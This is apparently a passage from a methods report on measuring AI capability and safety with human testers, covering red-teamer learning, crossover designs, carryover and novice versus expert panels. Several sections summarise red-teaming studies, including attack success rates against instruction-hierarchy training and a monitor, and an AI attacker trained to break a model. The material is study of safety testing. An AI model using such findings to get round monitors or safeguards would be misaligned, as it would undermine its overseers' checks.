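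Vidgen and colleagues' data do not show how large this effect was, but a rough calculation can illustrate its possible size. Suppose practice would have raised the annotators' success rate against an unchanged model from 50% to 62%, and improved their odds of success against the final version by the same factor. With only their first-round skill, they would have tricked the final version about 19% of the time instead of 27.7%.

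Retraining can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction, making the model's improvement look larger than it is. After the second round, Vidgen and colleagues found that their model did substantially worse on entries by annotators whose work was missing from its training data. If a developer trains a model on its red team's attacks and then asks the same team to test it again, the team's success rate may fall further than a new team's would. Because the team's own learning makes the improvement look smaller, the net bias could go either way.

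### How much testers differ

Differences in skill between red-teamers are much better documented than improvement with practice. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022) collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how effective each worker was and found that some were clearly better than others.

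Ganguli and colleagues randomly assigned testers to models and did not tell them which one they had. Their main comparisons between models held up after they adjusted for each tester's average effectiveness, how harmful the tester's stated aim was, and the recruitment website, so differences in who tested which model are unlikely to explain their results.

The adjustment does not account for learning, because it gives each tester one fixed level of skill. It treats someone whose success rate rises from 20% to 40% as roughly a 30% tester throughout. The analysis also has no term for practice or date.

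Dates could matter here because the researchers needed attacks on one of the less protected models to train the scoring system behind their two stronger safety methods. Many of those attacks must have come first, so any testers who returned would have had more experience by the time they attacked the safer models. If that experience helped them, the study understated the benefit of the safety methods.

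The scores also relied partly on the testers' own judgement, because testers rated their success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. When other people reviewed 1,000 of the conversations, agreement on the ratings was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Testers who rate more generously or more strictly over time will seem to have gained or lost skill.

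Walter (2026) and two co-authors also found large differences in two experiments with 1,075 people, reported in Walter's doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*. Participants each had three chats with the same unchanged model and tried to make it produce harassing text, while a live score showed them how well they were doing. Some earned bonuses based on harassment alone, while others earned bonuses based on harassment multiplied by novelty, which the researchers hoped would lead people to find a wider range of failures.

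The novelty bonus lowered average harassment and left novelty about the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, harassment averaged 0.16 with the bonus and 0.22 without it in the first experiment, and 0.19 and 0.24 in the second. Under both payment schemes, participants with above-median performance produced nearly all of the combined score, a larger gap than splitting people by performance guarantees.

A tester's novelty-weighted score could fall even as they became more skilled, which is a drawback for measuring learning. Walter's score compares each output with those that everyone in the same group has already found, so it tends to fall as the collection grows.

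### When the average rises but no individual has improved through practice

Because testers differ so much, a team's average success rate can change when their shares of the attempts change. Suppose five testers succeed in 10% of attempts and five others in 40%. If each makes 20 attempts in the first week, the overall rate is 25%. In the second week, the weaker testers make only 5 attempts each, while the stronger ones make 35 each. The overall rate rises to 36%, although nobody has improved.

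The effect is the same when weak testers drop out altogether, and a bonus for each success gives them a reason to leave. Analysts can avoid the problem by comparing only people who took part both times and giving each person equal weight.

Shared tips are harder to account for. If one of 20 testers finds an effective approach in the first week and tells the rest, all 20 may improve in the second. The team has become better at making the model fail, but only one person learned by practising. An analyst who treats the 20 improvements as independent will overstate how quickly people learn alone and be far too confident in the estimate.

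Sharing among red-teamers makes it harder to measure how much each one learns. But if a developer wants to estimate the best performance red-teamers can achieve, preventing sharing could make the model look safer than it is.

An organisation can also use written instructions to pass on what it has learned. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 using human testers and 190 using automated methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and the time allowed from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises may therefore produce figures that look comparable even though their testers had very different amounts of guidance and practice.

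Feffer and colleagues adapted the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, with programs as the attackers. Removing failed responses left 20,812 results. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. When the instructions defined harm, 15.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 18.7% when they didn't. Medium-length instructions led to a lower success rate than short or long ones. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker.

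The effects of examples and definitions are uncertain because whether a version had them depended on which of the five original exercises it came from, and other differences between those exercises could be responsible. The researchers did deliberately vary the type of harm named in the instructions. A typical difference between types of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical difference between target models. Both figures are rough because they are based on only three types of harm and five models.

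Feffer and colleagues say their simulations are no substitute for studies with people. But if human testers respond similarly, a team that improves its guidelines between two model versions could see its success rate change even if its members' skill and the model's strength stay the same.

### OpenAI's test with 127 red-teamers

A more recent human test comes from OpenAI. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow more trusted instructions when instructions conflict. For example, an instruction from the company running a service should override a contrary request from a user. The researchers then asked 127 people in the United States to make three systems break their higher-priority instructions: GPT-5-Mini, the same model after the training, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its answers.

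Each person attempted ten different types of task, attacking one system in each. They could try repeatedly, and the main success rate is the share of tasks in which they eventually succeeded.

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| With new training | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| With new training and monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

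People made more attempts against the newly trained model and still succeeded less often, so a lack of effort does not explain the drop. Guo and colleagues do not say whether they randomised the systems each person attacked or their order. They also do not report results by position in the sequence, such as a person's first task compared with their tenth.

The order in which testers attacked the models could matter because they had a lot of practice. The table implies about 34,000 attempts in total, or 270 per person. Learning would have made the new training look less effective than it was if people mostly attacked the original model first, and more effective if they mostly attacked it last.

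Learning is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 36.2% to 11.7%. Even if everyone had attacked the original model last, practice would have had to more than quadruple the odds of success. The lone annotator's rise from 0.44 to 0.61 in 2022 roughly doubled the odds, and even that may have been luck. But a modest order effect or chance could explain the further fall from 11.7% to 7.1%.

The tasks in the table add up to only 804. If 127 people had each completed ten, there would have been 1,270, and the paper does not explain the difference. The three systems have almost equal numbers of tasks, so people do not seem to have abandoned one system much more than another. They may still have abandoned the tasks they found hardest, which would raise all three success rates.

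Guo and colleagues tried to stop people from sharing their work. The prize for each combination grew by $30 for every person assigned to it, and everyone who succeeded split the total. Most combinations had 17 testers, so a sole winner would receive $510, while 17 winners would receive $30 each. This gave people a good reason to keep their methods from others attacking the same combination, but much less reason to keep them from someone attacking a different system.

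The same paper includes a clearer case of an attacker learning against an unchanged model, though this attacker was a program. The researchers trained an AI attacker by rewarding it whenever it made the newly trained model fail. Its success rate started low and rose gradually as it trained, and it rose more slowly when the target had the monitor. People and programs learn differently, but the result shows how much an attack success rate can depend on the attacker's training.

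None of these studies reports measuring learning by randomising the order in which the same red-teamers tested successive versions of a model. They therefore give no reliable estimate of how far practice raises the success rate in a modern red-teaming exercise.

### Hours until the first failure

Some measures of safety use time instead of a success rate, such as the hours testers need to produce a first failure. A longer time may mean a stronger model, but it may also mean slower or less skilled testers. With the same model, Romero Diaz and colleagues spent about 26 minutes per successful question when working alone, 46 in pairs and 74 in threes, counting the time of everyone present.

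If a team makes r attempts an hour and each has the same chance p of success, the average time to the first success is 1/(rp) hours. With 20 attempts an hour and a 0.5% chance of success, that is 10 hours. Practice can shorten this time by raising r or p. If a team has become twice as productive since it tested the previous version, and the new version also takes an average of 10 hours, the new version is twice as hard to break.

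A single strong tester can determine the result. Suppose four members of a team each find an average of 0.02 failures an hour, and a fifth finds 0.5. Working at the same time, the five take an average of 1.7 hours to find the first failure. Without the fifth, the average is 12.5 hours, and the model appears about seven times as safe.

One observed time is also a poor estimate of the average. If the chance of success stays constant and a team finds its first failure after 10 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 3 to 400 hours. Comparing two versions by one time each could therefore miss a large difference in strength or show one that doesn't exist.

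Time limits create a further problem because some testers run out of time before they succeed. Suppose each tester has 10 hours, and one model fails on average once every 10 hours of testing and another once every 100. Among the testers who succeed, the average time is 4.2 hours for the first model and 4.9 for the second, which makes the models look almost equally safe. But 63% of testers succeed with the first model and only 10% with the second.

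## What does varying the order of models correct, and what does it leave uncorrected?

If half the testers use model A before model B and the other half use B before A, general practice and fatigue no longer favour either model. But varying the order does not correct for unequal learning. If using A prepares people for B better than using B prepares them for A, the comparison still favours B, no matter how many people take part.

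### Two models in two orders

In a crossover design, each tester uses both models in a randomly assigned order. Scores can change in the second half whichever model testers used first, for example because they know the task better or are tired. This is called the period effect. Carryover is any additional change that depends on which model they used first.

Let d be the true difference between the models, which is A's average score on first use minus B's. Let p be the period effect, cA the carryover from using A first, and cB the carryover from using B first. If B's average score on first use is b, the two groups have these average scores:

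| Group | First half | Second half | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | A: b + d | B: b + p + cA | d − p − cA |
| B first | B: b | A: b + d + p + cB | d + p + cB |

The average of the last column is d + (cB − cA)/2. The period effect cancels because it counts against A in one group and for A in the other. The carryovers cancel only if they are equal. Liu and Zhang (2026) derive the same formula in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* and show that the carryovers can vary from person to person and still cancel, as long as the two averages match.

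Suppose models A and B are equally good. Testers get an acceptable result 50% of the time with the first model they use, and practice adds 10 points whichever model they practised on. If everyone uses A first, A scores 50% and B scores 60%, so B looks 10 points better. If half the testers use B first, each model scores 50% in one group and 60% in the other, so both average 55% and the false difference disappears.

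This works automatically only if the groups are the same size, and equal groups can become unequal when people drop out. If 60 testers use A first and 40 use B first, a simple average over all sessions gives A 54% and B 56%. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the difference between the models within each group and averaging the two differences. Liu and Zhang recommend a regression that does the same thing, with terms for the model, the half of the study and the combination of the two.

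Testers also need new tasks for the second model, because they would already know the answers to the first set. If the tasks paired with model B are easier, B will look better in both orders. Researchers therefore also have to vary which tasks go with which model, making four groups instead of two.

### When people learn more from one model than the other

Now suppose that using A first adds 15 points to people's scores on B, while using B first adds 5 points to their scores on A. The models are still equally good on first use, with scores of 50%. People who start with A then score 65% on B, and people who start with B then score 55% on A. B averages 57.5% and A averages 52.5%, so B scores 5 points higher in the counterbalanced study. The formula gives the same result: 0 + (5 − 15)/2 = −5.

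A model that explains its answers well could therefore lose a comparison. A larger study would not fix the problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

In red-teaming, the same gap can hide an improvement. Suppose testers break A, an old version, 50% of the time on first use, and B, a safer version, 40% of the time. If attacking A first again adds 15 points to the success rate on B, and attacking B first adds 5 points to the rate on A, the average success rates are 52.5% for A and 47.5% for B, so the measured improvement is 5 points instead of 10. Testers might well learn more from the weaker version because more of their attacks succeed, but they might also learn more from the stronger one because they have to work harder.

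The four averages in the 15-and-5 example have a second possible explanation. People may learn the same general skill from either model, but that skill may raise scores by 15 points on B and only 5 on A. B would then be 10 points better for practised users, and the two models would be equal only for beginners. The difference matters to an employer choosing a model for daily use, but a crossover with only two orders cannot distinguish the two explanations.

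Adding two groups that each use one model for both halves would show which explanation is correct. The table shows the second-half scores expected under each explanation.

| Group | If people learn more from A | If the skill is worth more on B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 65% | 65% |
| B, then A | 55% | 55% |
| A, then A | 65% | 55% |
| B, then B | 55% | 65% |

Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, point out that the usual crossover has no groups that use the same model in both halves. They suggest randomising testers again before the second half, which would add those groups. The second half then gives a fair comparison of the models among testers with some practice. However, only about half the testers use both models, so the study loses much of the precision that comes from comparing people with themselves.

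### Three or more models

Four models can be tested in 24 orders. A Latin square uses only four of these orders and puts each model in every position once, so that general practice affects all the models equally. Penn State's *15.3 – Definitions with a Crossover Design*, a page from an online statistics course, gives the three designs below.

| Group | Simple Latin square | Balanced Latin square | Balanced, last model repeated |
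|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B C D | A B C D D |
| 2 | B C D A | B D A C | B D A C C |
| 3 | C D A B | C A D B | C A D B B |
| 4 | D A B C | D C B A | D C B A A |

In the simple square, three of the four groups use B straight after A, and nobody uses C or D straight after A. Whatever people learn from A therefore helps B most. In the balanced square, each model comes straight after every other model exactly once. One balanced square is enough for an even number of models, but an odd number needs two, so three models need six orders and five models need ten.

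Balancing the order of models reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because a model never follows itself and so never benefits from what people learned from it. According to Penn State's *15.5 – Higher-order Carryover Effects*, unequal carryover still distorts the comparison in a balanced design. Repeating the last model in each sequence solves this, because each model then follows every model once, including itself.

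That solution assumes carryover lasts only one session. The course notes treat longer-lasting carryover as usually negligible, which makes sense for a drug that leaves the body. But a tester who learns a useful technique while testing the first model may still be using it with the fourth.

Suppose four models are equally good, and using A adds 12 points to later scores while using the others adds nothing. The table shows how far each of the other models appears to lead A.

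| Design | If the gain lasts one session | If the gain is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Latin square | B 9 points, C 0, D 0 | B 9 points, C 6, D 3 |
| Balanced Latin square | 3 points each | 6 points each |
| Balanced, last model repeated | 0 | 4.8 points each |

If learning is permanent, even the most elaborate of the three designs makes A look almost 5 points worse than it is. The balanced designs affect the scores of B, C and D equally, but the simple square creates a ranking among them that doesn't reflect differences between the models.

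### Why a break does not remove learning

Drug trials deal with carryover by leaving a gap between treatments, called a washout period, so the first drug can leave the body. Penn State's *15.2 – Disadvantages* gives five times the drug's half-life as an example of a suitable gap. According to the same page, a gap may not help if the first treatment changes people permanently, for example when they learn from an educational test.

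A break between two chatbots can reduce testers' fatigue, but it won't remove all they have learned about prompting or the task. They may forget some of it, but perhaps not the same amount for each model. A long break also gives the developer more time to update a model before the second half.

*Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2024) uses "behavioral carry-over" to mean lasting changes in what people do. Its example is an HIV-prevention trial in which 247 girls and young women used a monthly vaginal ring for six months and a daily pill for another six, in random order. People used to the ring, which needs almost no attention for a month, might find a daily pill more of a burden.

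The share of participants who used the product consistently was 7.6 percentage points higher for the ring in the first half and 8.4 points higher in the second. Shi and Ye conclude that carryover probably made little difference, since the two figures are close. But with 247 people, the difference between the two figures has a standard error of at least 9 points, so the study could easily have missed a substantial carryover gap.

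### Testing for carryover first

Researchers have long tried to solve the problem with a two-stage procedure. They first test whether the difference between the treatments changes between the first and second halves. If the change is statistically significant, they take it as a sign of unequal carryover and use only the first half. Otherwise they combine both halves. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* followed this procedure separately for each outcome, and used only first-half data for a calculation test because carryover was significant.

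The statistician Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that the procedure is unreliable. One problem is that the preliminary test often misses carryover large enough to matter. It compares people's total scores between groups, so differences in skill add noise that the main comparison largely removes.

In the earlier example of two equally good models with carryovers of 15 and 5 points, suppose 100 people take part, their scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5. The preliminary test detects the 10-point carryover gap only about 30% of the time. When it misses the gap, the researchers combine both halves, and B's false 5-point lead is statistically significant about 70% of the time. Overall, the two-stage procedure wrongly identifies one model as better in about half of such studies, when the rate should be 5%.

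Using only the first half after a significant test doesn't fully solve the problem either. The test is more likely to be significant when the first-half result differs from the second by chance, so the first-half results that researchers end up using are unrepresentative. In the example, these results favour A by about 4 points on average, whereas always using the first half would favour neither model.

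Liu and Zhang calculated how the procedure would perform in a political survey experiment with 453 people. Its 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, would do so 92.4% of the time with no carryover gap and 43.3% of the time in the worst case. The worst case occurred at a gap of 0.19 points on a three-point scale, but the smallest gap the preliminary test could reliably detect was 0.34 points. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, reports that researchers were still using the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman criticized it.

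Liu and Zhang suggest asking how large the carryover gap would have to be to overturn the result. It would have to be at least twice the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. If B leads by 12 points with a standard error of 2, the interval starts at about 8, so only a gap of about 16 points or more would remove statistical significance. If B leads by 5 points with the same standard error, a gap of just over 2 points is enough.

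When this check was applied to eight papers with significant results, the estimated carryover gap was, on average, about a third of the size of the effect, and it would have had to be 1.17 times the effect to overturn the result. This is encouraging for survey experiments, but people answering a survey question have much less to learn than people working with a chatbot for an hour.

### How often researchers account for order

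Many software engineering experiments use crossover designs, in which people try two methods or tools in turn, so they give some idea of what to expect from AI assessments. In *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) screened 136 publications that cited a set of guidelines for analysing crossovers and found 48 eligible studies, which reported 67 experiments with a median of 21 participants.

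Only 24 of the 67 experiments properly accounted for practice or fatigue between periods, and 26 accounted for the sequence in which people used the methods. Two included carryover in their statistical model, six tested for it separately, and 17 mentioned it as a limitation without analysing it. The other 42 either ignored it or claimed that the design had made it negligible. Three experiments included a washout period, which lasted 30 minutes in one, a day in another, and an unreported time in the third.

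No experiment followed the guidelines completely. Frattini and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound for the field, because all the researchers in the sample had at least cited the guidelines.

However, the fact that only two experiments modelled carryover exaggerates how much researchers neglected it. A crossover with two methods and two orders produces only four averages. After estimating the overall level, the difference between the methods and the period effect, researchers can estimate only one more quantity. That quantity could reflect carryover, a chance difference between the groups, or a difference between the methods that changes with practice. Researchers who included a term for sequence therefore could not estimate carryover separately.

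Leaving out the period effect does less harm. If the groups are the same size, the estimated difference between the models stays correct, but practice makes it look noisier than it is. If practice adds 10 points and people's score differences between the two models have a standard deviation of 20, ignoring the period inflates the standard error by about 12%.

Small samples are a more serious obstacle. With 21 people and scores as variable as in the earlier example, a preliminary test would have an 80% chance of detecting carryover only if the gap were about 42 points.

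### How using AI first changes later unaided work

Some uplift studies, including one in biology, have the same people work both with and without AI. Unequal carryover is especially likely in these studies because the two conditions give people different practice. People who start without AI practise the task itself, while those who start with AI may mainly practise asking for answers.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments on what happens when people lose access to AI. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final questions, which participants could skip. The table shows the results for those questions.

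| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI first | Solved, no AI | Skipped, AI first | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that check by using the AI. The control group lost 43 of 163 people, while the AI group lost only 6 of 191. In the repeat experiment, the researchers screened everyone with unaided questions beforehand, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

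A 6-point gap could make AI look more helpful than it is in a crossover. Suppose that working alone first raises people's later scores by the same amount whether or not they then use AI. People who use AI first then score 6 points too low in their unaided half, so averaging the two orders overstates the benefit of AI by 3 points. With the 13-point gap from the reading experiment, the overstatement would be 6.5 points.

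The size of this effect probably depends on the setting. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same amount regardless of how many questions they solved, and gave the AI the correct solutions in advance. In the repeated fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference between these groups may have another cause. Uplift studies that pay for correct results may see a smaller drop, since people have more reason to keep trying.

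Other experiments have found losses that last longer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with access to GPT-4 performed 48% better on practice problems but scored 17% lower than the control group on a later exam without it. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a trial by Barcaui with 120 people found that chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another trial described in that review, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz.

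Using AI can also improve later unaided work, in which case an AI/no-AI crossover would understate AI's benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI learned more in the same amount of time and did better on unaided tests, both immediately and a week later. The paper also cites results in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not.

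Some studies have found no clear change in either direction. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game better with AI help but had no reliable advantage once the help was removed. Yet they rated their success in the unaided round higher than people who had never had help rated theirs. The effect of AI help on self-ratings can therefore persist even when its effect on performance doesn't, which matters for studies that ask participants how well they did.

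Comparisons based on whether people chose to use AI are weaker evidence. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people who find the puzzles hard may be more likely to ask for help.

Researchers can't remove the bias by subtracting a standard correction, because using AI first can help, harm or make no difference. The way an AI system helps also seems to matter, so two models could differ in their carryover. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that in Bastani and colleagues' trial, a version designed to guide students largely prevented the harm. But these experiments measured people's skill at the task itself, so they do not show whether one chatbot teaches more about prompting than another.

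### When separate groups are safer

A between-subject design, in which each person tests only one model, is the surest way to prevent carryover between models, but it requires many more people. Shi and Ye show that, without carryover, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a between-subject design for the same precision, where ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. With ρ = 0.5, the crossover needs a quarter as many.

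Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. They need about 500 people in separate groups, or about 125 in a crossover if the correlation is 0.5. Testing time falls only by half, from 500 sessions to 250, because each person in the crossover does two sessions. The correlation may also be lower than 0.5. In the published survey experiments that Liu and Zhang reviewed, the median was about 0.27. At that correlation, the crossover would need a little over a third as many people as separate groups, rather than a quarter.

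A crossover can still be a better choice than separate groups when carryover is somewhat unequal, because its estimate is less noisy. *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986) concludes that carryover large enough to favour separate groups is often unlikely. But the paper concerns treatments for chronic disease, where a drug's effect can wear off, so it gives less reassurance about learning.

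How much carryover a study can tolerate depends on its size. The table assumes the same standard deviation of 20 points and correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the carryover gap at which combining both halves is no more accurate, on average, than using the first half alone.

| Testers | Standard error, both halves | Standard error, first half only | Carryover gap at which they are equally accurate |
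|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.7 points | 7.3 points | 12.6 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |

With the 10-point gap from the earlier example, a study with 30 testers would do better to combine both halves, while one with 100 testers would do better to use only the first. A crossover may therefore suit a small team of specialists even though it would be a poor choice for a large online study. The small team's estimate is still biased, and its confidence interval does not account for the bias.

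Ho and Min advise against counterbalanced designs for estimating average effects unless practical constraints require them, because nobody can confirm in advance that carryover will be equal. Liu and Zhang are more favourable, partly because the first half of a crossover is a valid between-subject experiment. Researchers who collect the second half can still analyse the first half alone, provided they choose their main analysis before seeing the results.

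The evidence favours separate groups for comparing people with and without AI, since the two conditions leave people with different skills. It is less clear for comparing two similar chatbots, because nobody seems to have measured how much carryover differs between them. A crossover is reasonable there if the researchers report how large a difference in carryover would change their conclusion.

First-half data mostly reflect first-use performance. To measure practised performance, researchers need separate groups that each spend the full practice time on one model, or enough sessions per person to estimate the whole learning curve.

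## Should the testers be novices, experts or both?

The choice depends on whose performance the assessment needs to estimate. Novices show what newcomers get from a model, while people who know both the subject and AI systems come closest to the best performance obtainable with it. A mixed panel can also show how much the result depends on the user, but it needs far more people than developers used in the safety tests they published in 2026.

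### Two kinds of expertise

An "expert" tester may know the subject or be good at working with AI. A virologist, for example, may never have used a chatbot for research. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill with AI is distinct from skill at solving problems alone, which is a reason to measure the two separately. The table shows what testers with each combination of subject knowledge and AI skill can estimate.

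| | Little skill with AI | Much skill with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Little subject knowledge** | First-use performance of the public, or of a novice attacker | Practised performance of outsiders, such as an amateur who has spent months with chatbots |
| **Much subject knowledge** | First-use performance of professionals who are new to AI | Practised performance of professionals, and the closest estimate of best obtainable performance |

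Even testers with both kinds of expertise may miss some of what a model can do. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that getting the most scientific help from a model is error-prone even for expert researchers with long experience of language models. The best result from a small expert panel is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

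Red-teaming can call for expertise in both AI and the subject, at different stages. Getting past a refusal mainly takes skill with AI, but judging whether the answer would help someone make a weapon takes knowledge of the subject. A tester without that knowledge may count an attack as successful even though the answer would not work.

### How experts can hide a model's errors

Novices usually have more to learn than experts because they are learning both the subject and how the model behaves, so their scores are more likely to change while the model stays the same. Experts' scores may be steadier, but partly because experts notice bad answers and ask for better ones.

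Suppose a model's first answer is wrong 30% of the time. Experts spot 80% of the wrong answers and novices spot 20%, and anyone who spots an error gets the model to correct it. Experts then end up with a right answer 94% of the time and novices 76%. An update raises the model's error rate to 40%. The experts' score falls by 2 points, to 92%, while the novices' score falls by 8 points, to 68%. Researchers with a small expert panel would probably miss the change if they looked only at final scores. They could still detect it by counting corrections, which experts now make in 32% of tasks instead of 24%.

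Anthropic observed this difference in tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, described in a September 2026 system card. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Some of the errors were large, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. The company gives no error counts for either group, so the size of the difference is unknown.

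Subject knowledge may also improve the answers a tester gets. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied 60 people with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items for imaginary survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. Those who began with a better ranking got better advice. The advice also contained more wrong items when the participant's first ranking did. Some situations may have been harder for both the people and the model, and the analysis of advice quality, as described in the paper, did not adjust for this.

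If novices get worse answers and notice fewer of the errors, their ratings are a poor guide to how much a model helped. Several experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card, one of them cautioned that people may get this impression because they can't recognise errors outside their own field. In a June 2026 trial with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that teams without weapons expertise reported moderate to high uplift at most steps of a plan, yet every plan had critical gaps. The model may still have helped these teams, but only outside graders could show how far their plans were from workable.

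### The case for each panel

The testers should be novices when the decision is about novices. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the "High" level of biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It can reach the "Critical" level by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A panel of experts could not determine whether a model has reached the High level, because experts may already know what a novice would need to ask. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly notes that the concept of uplift is clearer once researchers describe the actor's motivations and resources.

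Novices improve with practice, so the gap between them and experts can shrink during a study. Suppose novices succeed on 30% of tasks at the start of a 16-hour study and gain 2 percentage points an hour, while experts start at 60% and gain half a point an hour. By the end, novices reach 62% and experts 68%, so the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 6. The average gap over the study is 18 points, which understates the gap for beginners and overstates it for practised users. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting scores after specified amounts of practice.

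A study can also be too short to show what novices could learn. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the effect of AI on learning may be very different over days than over weeks or months, but developers cannot always run long studies before a release.

The case for experts is strongest when one capable user can do a lot of harm. In Anthropic's experience, getting the best scientific performance from a model takes substantial knowledge of science, substantial skill with language models and often repeated attempts. The models' capabilities "rapidly diminished" when users steered them poorly. A novice panel could therefore make a model look much safer than it would be in the hands of a skilled attacker.

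Experts have their own drawbacks. They may bring phrasing habits from older models or avoid tasks at which an older model failed. Those who return for each new release also gain experience with the test. Anthropic reports that two experts who had tested Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same scenario higher feasibility scores when they worked on it with Mythos Preview. The newer model may have been better, but the experts had also worked on the scenario before.

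Ratings can also move the other way. Biology experts who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model equal or worse, although Anthropic judged it modestly more capable overall. The newer model may have been no better at this task, or the experts may have come to expect more. Adding some experts who have not taken part before would help separate these explanations.

A mixed panel can reveal differences that either group alone would miss. Suppose experts succeed 80% of the time with both model A and model B, while novices succeed 50% of the time with A and 65% with B. An expert panel would find no difference. The mixed panel shows that success with B depends less on the user's skill, which matters to a company releasing a chatbot to the public.

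That comparison needs a large sample. If every tester uses both models and half the testers are novices, comparing the two gaps takes about four times as many testers as comparing the models' overall averages with the same precision. The gap is also hard to interpret if the experts know more about both the subject and AI, because either kind of expertise could explain it. Researchers can hold one kind constant, for example by comparing biologists with non-biologists who have equal experience of AI.

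### Does training testers first solve the problem?

Some teams teach participants to use AI before a test so that differences in prompting skill matter less. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an appendix based on interviews with several people who had run uplift studies. The interviewees thought that skill with AI strongly affected how well the group with AI access performed. Many said this group often used the AI less than researchers expected. Some had also seen participants rely on it too much and forget that they could also search the internet.

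Testers who underuse or overuse the model perform worse than they could, so training them makes sense when the study aims to measure the best obtainable performance. If it aims to measure first-use performance, these mistakes should count in the results, and training testers to avoid them would make the model look more useful to newcomers than it is.

Training only the group with AI may also teach that group some biology or chemistry, and the study would then credit the AI with the benefit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that training both groups could avoid this. But the group without AI would then learn to use tools it must avoid during the study. Participants can often reach commercial chatbots after hours, and the lessons may make cheating more tempting.

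These are practitioners' opinions, and experiments give less reason to expect much from a short course. For *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (2024), Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues gave 29 journalists in Switzerland a two-hour session on writing prompts for ChatGPT-3.5. It covered techniques such as giving the model examples and asking it to reason step by step. Before and after the session, the journalists used the chatbot to turn a summary of a scientific article into a post of up to 280 characters. One article was about psychiatric hospitalisation and the other about gun violence, and the researchers randomly varied which came first.

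The journalists' average rating of their own expertise rose from 3.38 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant increase. Their rating of the chatbot's helpfulness fell from 4.93 to 4.76, which may be due to chance (p = 0.073). A separate group of 285 readers rated the posts on ten qualities, such as clarity and engagement, and none of these ratings changed significantly.

An expert who did not know which posts came after the training scored each post for accuracy, subtracting a point for each error and adding one for each useful detail. The table shows the average scores.

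| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric article first | Psychiatric article: −2.31 | Gun violence article: −1.06 |
| Gun violence article first | Gun violence article: −0.15 | Psychiatric article: −1.08 |

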